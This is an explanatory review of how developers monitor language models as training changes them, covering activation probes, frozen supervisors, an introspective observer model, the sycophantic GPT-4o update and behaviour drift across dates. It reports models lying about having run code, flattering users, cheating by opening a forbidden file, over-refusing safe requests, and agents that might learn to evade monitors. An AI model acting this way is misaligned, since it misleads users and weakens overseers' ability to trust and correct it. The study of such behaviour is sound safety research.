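All training changes a model's internal activity, so an evaluator needs to know how much of the change comes from ordinary learning. Nghiem and colleagues measured this with questions about extreme sports. They paired each dangerous answer in an existing dataset with a harmless answer to the same question, written by GPT-4o. They trained each of the four models three times on the dangerous answers and three times on the harmless ones, which produced 24 runs and 312 checkpoints.

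By the end of training, the models trained on dangerous answers gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with at most 0.46% for the others. The monitor had a miss rate of 6.2% and a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. The six dangerous checkpoints it missed had misalignment rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, only slightly above the threshold.

Harmless training moved Llama's activity 72% as far as harmful training did, and Qwen's 65% as far. But the monitor predicted misalignment rates for the harmless runs that were only 21% as high for Llama and 39% as high for Qwen. It could tell the runs apart because it used the combination of the seven movements, and that combination differed between harmful and harmless training.

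A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the calibration runs. Along this axis, the student became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. Two Llama runs moved equally far along it, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the one trained on misinformation. The table compares monitors that used different measurements on the three new datasets.

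| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along all seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along the main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Dangerous checkpoints had usually moved further than other checkpoints, so distance is still informative. The choice of traits also matters. A monitor using seven directions for neutral traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

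The single persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints, but its false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Almost half of the checkpoints in this test were dangerous, which is unlikely in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 checkpoints were dangerous, the persona vector would catch about 96 of them and raise about 2,500 false alarms. The seven-trait monitor would catch about 98 and raise about 200 false alarms, so only about one in three of its alarms would be correct.

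The calibration data need examples of both harmful and harmless training. In a later analysis, Nghiem and colleagues left out the three datasets of harmful advice, and the miss rate was 7.6%. When they also left out extreme sports, the only remaining dataset that made all four models dangerous, the miss rate rose to 68.0%. A developer who has never seen the student become dangerous may therefore be unable to calibrate such a monitor.

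### How a fixed probe goes out of date

A probe consists of a direction and a threshold, and further training can make either outdated. Suppose harmful answers average a reading of 2, harmless ones average −2, and the threshold is 0. If training lowers every reading by 3, harmful answers will average −1 and the probe will accept most of them. A new threshold of −3 would separate the two groups as well as before. But if training changes the direction in which harmful and harmless answers differ, adjusting the threshold may not help, in which case someone has to fit a new probe.

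A measure called AUROC helps distinguish these problems. It is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It depends only on the order of the readings, so it stays the same when they all fall by 3.

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitors on LoRA training, then applied them to runs that trained all the weights. The change in training method mainly affected the threshold. AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the miss rate rose to about 22%. Monitors calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but recalibrating on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

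Recalibration did not restore reliable detection in models that were already misaligned when training began. This may be because the monitor measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, which is informative only if the model was well behaved at the start.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studied a harder case, in which the probe also provides the training signal. Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen took two models that readily complied with harmful requests and trained them to lower their readings on a harmfulness probe. With a frozen probe, training moved the models' activity across the probe's fixed boundary, and the readings reached their target. Much of the harmful behaviour remained, however, and the models still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

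When the researchers instead refitted the probe after every update, harmfulness fell much further and general ability barely changed. New probes fitted to the students' activity after training could still distinguish harmful from harmless text, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 of probes fitted to the original models. For dishonesty, tested in a third model, the AUROC was 0.99 before training and 0.98 to 0.99 after.

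These results bear on a dispute about whether developers should ever train a model on readings of its internal activity. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued against it in 2025, and others share the concern that it may make the readings unreliable without improving the model's behaviour. The frozen probe failed in this way, but the results with refitted probes are evidence against an absolute ban. Training with refitted probes did not always produce good answers, however. When asked how to make a bomb, one student trained this way gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and other answers were garbled.

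Training puts much less optimization pressure on a probe that only monitors the student than on one whose output is part of the reward. But the reward can still change the activity the probe reads, so the probe's accuracy needs regular testing.

### Reading the frozen original instead

Prasad and colleagues kept their probe accurate in another way, by having it read a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processed the student's text. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues, who work at Goodfire like Prasad's team, used this method to reward two students for harmless answers. After training, they took a harmfulness probe fitted to the original model and applied it unchanged to each student's own activity.

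| How the harm reading entered training | AUROC of the original probe on the students |
|---|---|
| Not used | 0.87 |
| As a reward, read from the frozen original | 0.84–0.85 |
| As a reward, read from the student itself | 0.84–0.85 |
| By adjusting the student's activity directly | 0.52–0.64 |

Reading the reward from the frozen copy preserved most of the probe's accuracy, but reading it from the student preserved just as much. The probe's accuracy depended on whether the reading served only as a reward. A reward changes which answers the student tends to write. In the method in the last row, which resembles the one from Zurich and Tübingen, training also acts directly on the activity that the probe reads. Even then, new probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 after 50 updates.

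A second experiment, in which a model could cheat at an arithmetic game by opening a forbidden file, gave a similar result. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when training adjusted the activity directly, but only to between 87% and 90% when the probe's reading served as a reward. Refitted probes reached 97% to 98% accuracy in every case.

An accurate harmfulness probe did not guarantee a useful student. The reward from the frozen original model cut harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the students refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, their answers turned into moralising passages and repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores. A supervisor that measures only one trait therefore needs to be combined with other tests. The harmfulness experiments used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and mostly one run per setting, so small differences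 between methods may be chance.

A good way to check whether a probe is out of date is to run texts already labelled harmful or harmless through the current student and see how well the probe separates them. Measuring how far the trait's direction has turned is a worse check because it can mislead. In one of Fel and colleagues' runs with the frozen copy, the direction for harmfulness turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. If the old probe can't separate the labelled texts, Fel and colleagues suggest trying, in order, a new probe of the same simple kind, a more complex probe, a probe on another layer, and finally a separate model. Refitting the simple probe was enough in most of their experiments, including one where the old probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.30.

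Prasad and colleagues' reward probes worked on the trained student as well as on the original, which also suggests that probes can keep working after being used as a reward. The researchers caution that more training might change this.

The same study compared probes with a judge made from the same frozen model. The researchers generated up to 256 attempts at correcting each invented fact, then selected one using either the probes or Gemma's written scores. With 256 attempts, the probes' selections succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. Gemma's activity evidently contained information missing from its written scores, so a developer who keeps an old checkpoint as a supervisor may learn more from its activity than from its written judgments. However, the probes used for monitoring caught only 56% to 61% of invented claims in the trained student's text.

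However, a probe on the frozen original reads the original's response to the student's text, so it is still a check on outputs and cannot detect a fault that leaves no sign in the text. It also cannot use a concept that only the student has learned. In the delivery example, the frozen copy's activity would represent a box with no person inside. Only a probe on the student's own activity could detect what the student has learned.

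### An observer inside the student

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a monitor that shares the student's weights. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to act as an observer as well as an assistant. The observer answers questions about what the assistant has done or is likely to do. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer reported that the assistant had not run it.

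Because the two roles share weights, the observer has access to the computation that produced the assistant's answer. The researchers trained the observer only for accuracy, which they checked against the assistant's actual behaviour. Its average AUROC was 0.907 on tests that included flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the same transcripts and 0.776 for asking the assistant directly.

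Two larger models trained on the same questions about Qwen reached only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing weights accounts for much of the observer's advantage. This is better evidence than Nghiem and colleagues' study provides that a monitor with internal access can detect things a judge of outputs misses. But the advantage nearly disappeared when the monitors reasoned before stating a probability, with the observer scoring 0.823 and an outside model 0.822.

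The correct answers used to train the observer describe the assistant as it was before training. The researchers worry that if the assistant changes during training, the observer may learn to describe "an assistant that no longer exists in the model". To prevent this, they repeatedly trained the assistant back towards its original behaviour. The assistant still changed somewhat, and the observer scored 0.899 on the changed version, only slightly lower than before.

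That remedy would not suit a student that is supposed to keep learning, because it would undo useful changes along with harmful ones. The researchers suggest instead training the observer on new samples from the current assistant, but they have not tried this. The observer would need retraining each time the student changed substantially.

Every update to the shared weights can change the observer, so it isn't frozen either. The researchers think misalignment in the assistant could plausibly spread to the observer, and they advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant. Training the observer had already changed the assistant, whose answers to direct questions became much more reliable (0.892, up from 0.776). They did not test the observer on models given hidden goals by further training, which would be closer to harmful drift.

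### What refitting gives up

Developers freeze a supervisor to keep its standard fixed and its readings comparable over time. Refitting a probe can also preserve the standard if the labelled examples stay the same. The researchers in Zurich and Tübingen refitted their harmfulness probes on the same 1,500 labelled answers after each update, so their students could not influence what counted as harmful. If the labels came from the latest student, the standard could drift with it, as can happen when a developer replaces a judge with one made from the student.

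Fixed examples cover only the kinds of harm people knew about when they labelled the examples. A probe refitted on medical and financial advice may miss a new fault in how the student bills clients. Adding examples of that fault requires ground truth, as it does for a judge.

Refitting the probe makes its readings harder to compare over time. If the reading rises between March and June and someone refitted the probe in May, the rise may come from the new probe. An evaluator can reduce this problem by applying the old and new probes to the same version of the student at the changeover. This works only while the old probe is still accurate, so the evaluator should refit it before it fails.

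Internal monitors also require access to the weights or activations, so customers and outside evaluators who can use a model only through an API cannot run them. Calibrating the monitors also takes considerable effort. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues needed 12 training runs and behavioural scores for 156 checkpoints. A student that takes on new kinds of work would need new harmless comparisons, because movement that was unusual for its old work might be normal for the new work.

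For a developer who can meet these requirements, a probe on the student's own activity is a useful addition to a judge, especially between full behavioural tests. The developer still needs those tests to calibrate the probe and to find out when it has stopped working.

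## Evidence from deployed models and researchers' judgements

In the experiments so far, researchers usually knew which models they had made worse, but a developer who updates a model for hundreds of millions of people has to find out whether the update has made it worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that had done well in the company's tests, but withdrew it within days.

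### The GPT-4o update

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

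Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and trialled it with a small number of users. The behaviour test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. No release test specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

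Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results from the tests and the trial, and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for about five days.

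This blind spot arose because no test covered the behaviour. The fault became obvious within days of release, so even a modestly capable judge might have found it if asked to look for flattery. The user trial's weakness was that it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the training reward. A model trained to win approval would be likely to do well in such a trial, and recruiting more users would only have measured their approval more precisely.

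OpenAI chose the changes to GPT-4o, trained the model and decided to release it, so the model was not learning on its own. OpenAI doesn't mention using an earlier copy of GPT-4o as a judge, so the episode can't show whether one would have caught the fault. It does show that a developer can run many different checks and still approve a harmful change, and that keeping the previous version makes the change quick to reverse.

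OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates. The sycophancy tests address only the fault OpenAI had already found. Acting on testers' unease is more general, because a person can notice a problem that nobody has written a test for. But it could also block many harmless updates, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers' doubts are justified.

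### The same questions at different dates

People outside a company can look for changes in its models by asking them the same questions at different times. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are long outdated, but the comparison is still useful for learning how to interpret a changed score. The table shows some of the GPT-4 results.

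| Test | March | June | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% | The June version stopped reasoning step by step |
| Code that ran as delivered | 52% | 10% | The June version added formatting marks around the code |
| The same code without the extra text | 52% | 70% | The code itself had improved |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | OpenAI had probably strengthened the safety measures |
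| Questions that required searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% | The March version often broke the format that the software required |

The code results show most clearly that a lower score does not necessarily mean a worse model. A company that ran the code automatically would have seen most of it fail, but a programmer who copied it by hand, without the extra marks, would have found it better than before. The marks were still a fault, because the prompt had asked for code only.

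The prime-number result is also weaker evidence about mathematical ability than it seems. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version labelled nearly every number composite, so it scored close to 50%. Without an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. Most of the 33-point fall therefore came from the June version not following that instruction.

Whether a change is harmful can also depend on what people want from the model. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. A developer might consider this drop an improvement, but a researcher studying the model's political bias might not.

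An average score can also barely change even when many answers do. GPT-3.5's score on a US medical licensing exam fell by only 0.8 points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of these changes could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues measured chance variation on the opinion survey by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for one version and 7.0% for the other, compared with 27% between the March and June versions. Kaplan considers this the closest published counterpart to the null test, but notes that neither this study nor similar studies of deployed models report how small a change they could have detected.

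A more recent comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), studied how models respond to people who show signs of mania or believe in conspiracies. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations. A fixed version of GPT-5 from August 2025 graded each reply for bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and good behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

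The researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through an API in early October 2025, using the same 14 opening prompts as in their mid-August tests. The model had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but showed clearly more good than bad in October. ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same at both dates, which makes it less likely that a change in the judge or the simulated user caused the reversal. With only 14 conversations at each date, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

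Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such changes make safety testing practically worthless because the model in use tomorrow may differ from the one tested today. They tested gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that by design refers to whichever version ChatGPT is currently using, so the developer can replace the model without changing the name. An evaluator who wants a fixed baseline should use a dated model name, where one exists.

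Even then, the baseline may become unavailable. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tests whether models treat company founders differently according to their sex, origin or university. Only one of the four models in its first round was still available under the same name for the second.

A dated name may not guarantee a fixed model either. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), researchers used a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024 to evaluate agents that adapt themselves. The measured effect averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and the model's name had not changed, and concluded that the provider had silently updated the model. That is possible, but a software fault could also produce eight results of exactly zero, for example if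 a program could no longer read the evaluator's answers.

Testing more often helps to separate lasting changes from ordinary variation. *GardenBench* (2026) gives models the same tasks every day. During a nine-day trial in July 2026, some models' scores barely moved, while others moved enough to change the rankings. GPT-5.6 Sol peaked at almost 75% on 26 July, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored higher than it a few days earlier and again the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed GPT-5.6 Sol after release. The daily scores alone are not enough to establish whether that change caused any of the movement, and two tests several weeks apart would have provided even less evidence.

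A difference in test results between two dates can therefore show that a service's behaviour on the chosen questions has changed, if the difference is larger than the variation between repeated tests. It cannot show whether other behaviour changed or, without ground truth, whether the new behaviour is worse. The cause may also lie outside the model's weights, for example in the system prompt, safety filters, or software that sends sensitive conversations to a different model.

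Such additions may explain the differences Kirgis and colleagues found between ChatGPT's website and the API in October. ChatGPT-4o scored about 40% lower for bad behaviour on the website than through the API, and was 40 times as likely to suggest outside help. A supervisor that tests only the API may misjudge the product most people use.

### Following a learning system's path

In all these comparisons, a company changed the model. Systems that learn from use are a harder problem because each user's copy may change differently. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out how much current testing depends on the model staying frozen after release.

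Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how a learning system changes over time, instead of a single snapshot. They consider testing after every step of learning ideal but infeasible when systems change often and separately for each user. The conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) raises the same concern about methods built for a single fixed model. Its slides, *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), add that current evaluations cost too much to run continually. A service with a million separately learning copies would need a million audits for each round of checks.

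Pacchiardi and colleagues propose moving most of this work into a sandbox, a controlled setting where simulated users give a system many sessions of experience before its release. Evaluators would pause the learning at intervals and test what the system can do and how it tends to behave. For instance, a medical assistant might become worse at reasoning about patients' privacy after learning from many sympathetic conversations. Evaluators could run many such histories to estimate how often ordinary use leads to a dangerous change and how easily an attacker could cause one.

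The records would then be training data for a predictive monitor, which would use a system's current state and the inputs it is about to receive to forecast how its behaviour will change. A developer could run this monitor on every copy in use without repeating the full audit each time. The developer could stop the learning before the harm appears, whereas an ordinary judge can flag bad behaviour only after the system has produced it.

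Two properties of learning systems could defeat the plan. Tiny differences in experience might grow, as small disturbances do in the weather, until two nearly identical copies develop in very different ways. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which it reaches only after rare experiences. Sandbox tests could therefore miss a rare danger however many runs went well, although a single bad run would prove that a danger exists. A predictive monitor trained before release and then left unchanged is also a frozen supervisor, so it may fail when real users give the system experiences that the sandbox did not include.

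Pacchiardi and colleagues propose building systems whose learning is easier to predict. A developer could let a system learn only as far as forecasts remain reliable, and pause or reverse the learning when the monitor becomes uncertain. They accept that nobody yet knows whether a general-purpose system can be made predictable in this way, and they argue for the method but report no trial of it. The nearest example they cite is a model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation.

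Auditing a random sample of the copies in use would take less work. If 1% of copies have become dangerous, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The audit would show that the problem exists and about how common it is, but most of the dangerous copies would remain in use until someone looked for them.

None of these studies or company accounts reports checking a frozen supervisor against ground truth while a deployed model learned. Kirgis and colleagues' study comes closest, because it used a fixed judge and had two people grade conversations. On total good and bad behaviour, the judge's scores correlated at 0.65 and 0.67 with the two people's scores, which correlated at 0.52 with each other. But people graded only the later of the two ChatGPT-5 tests, so nobody can tell whether the judge's error rates had changed since August. The two people's grades for harmful advice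 correlated too weakly (0.09) to serve as ground truth.

Cursor could provide better evidence from Composer by having people grade random samples of each version's work without seeing the supervisor's verdicts, then publishing both the grades and the verdicts.

### What researchers expect

Without such a record, researchers' expectations are mostly a matter of judgement. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* surveyed AI safety researchers for a series on the subject. Ten people replied, one of whom asked for their answers not to be published. The five named respondents were three students and two staff members of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. The survey's organisers chose whom to ask and describe it as fairly low-effort. Every question was optional, and some received only six or seven answers, so the results are weak evidence of the opinions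 of the field as a whole.

Several questions concerned drift in which an agent reasons about its own goals and revises them. Eight of nine respondents expected learning agents based on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this reflection to cause significant goal drift in the first such agents able to do most jobs. One respondent thought reflection was more likely when an agent's goals conflicted or gave no clear guidance in a new situation, and less likely when the agent already had a single goal.

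The respondents agreed on very little. Their answers all fell on the same side of the midpoint on only 3 of the 18 numerical questions. On one of those three, everyone expected continual learning to give attackers more ways to corrupt a model through further training. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Five of seven respondents thought it less than 50% likely that learning agents would be widespread within three years.

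Respondents' comments on monitoring were also mixed. One suggested letting the monitor read the agent's memory, or a copy of it, but not send anything back. Another feared that agents would learn from experience how to get past a monitor, so just using one would be similar to training the agent against it. Some respondents also saw safety advantages, such as being able to correct minor faults more easily and to add marked examples of good and bad behaviour to an agent's memory.

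The team also collected views from people who had not taken part, including Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does. He compares the problem to holding your future self to your present values. According to the team's summary, he argues that restarting copies of the original model to monitor the learning model is a clever idea but far from a guarantee of safety.

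Others expect learning to take forms that may be easier to supervise. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in February 2026 that written skills and context would probably be enough for systems to keep learning. The weights would then stay unchanged, and people could inspect much of what the system had learned. The same month, Samuel Hammond wrote that he expected systems to turn each session's experience into a small change to the weights, and developers to use probes to confirm that the new model still matched the old one. If developers compared only successive versions, they would risk bio-creep, in which small changes that each pass the check add up to a harmful one.
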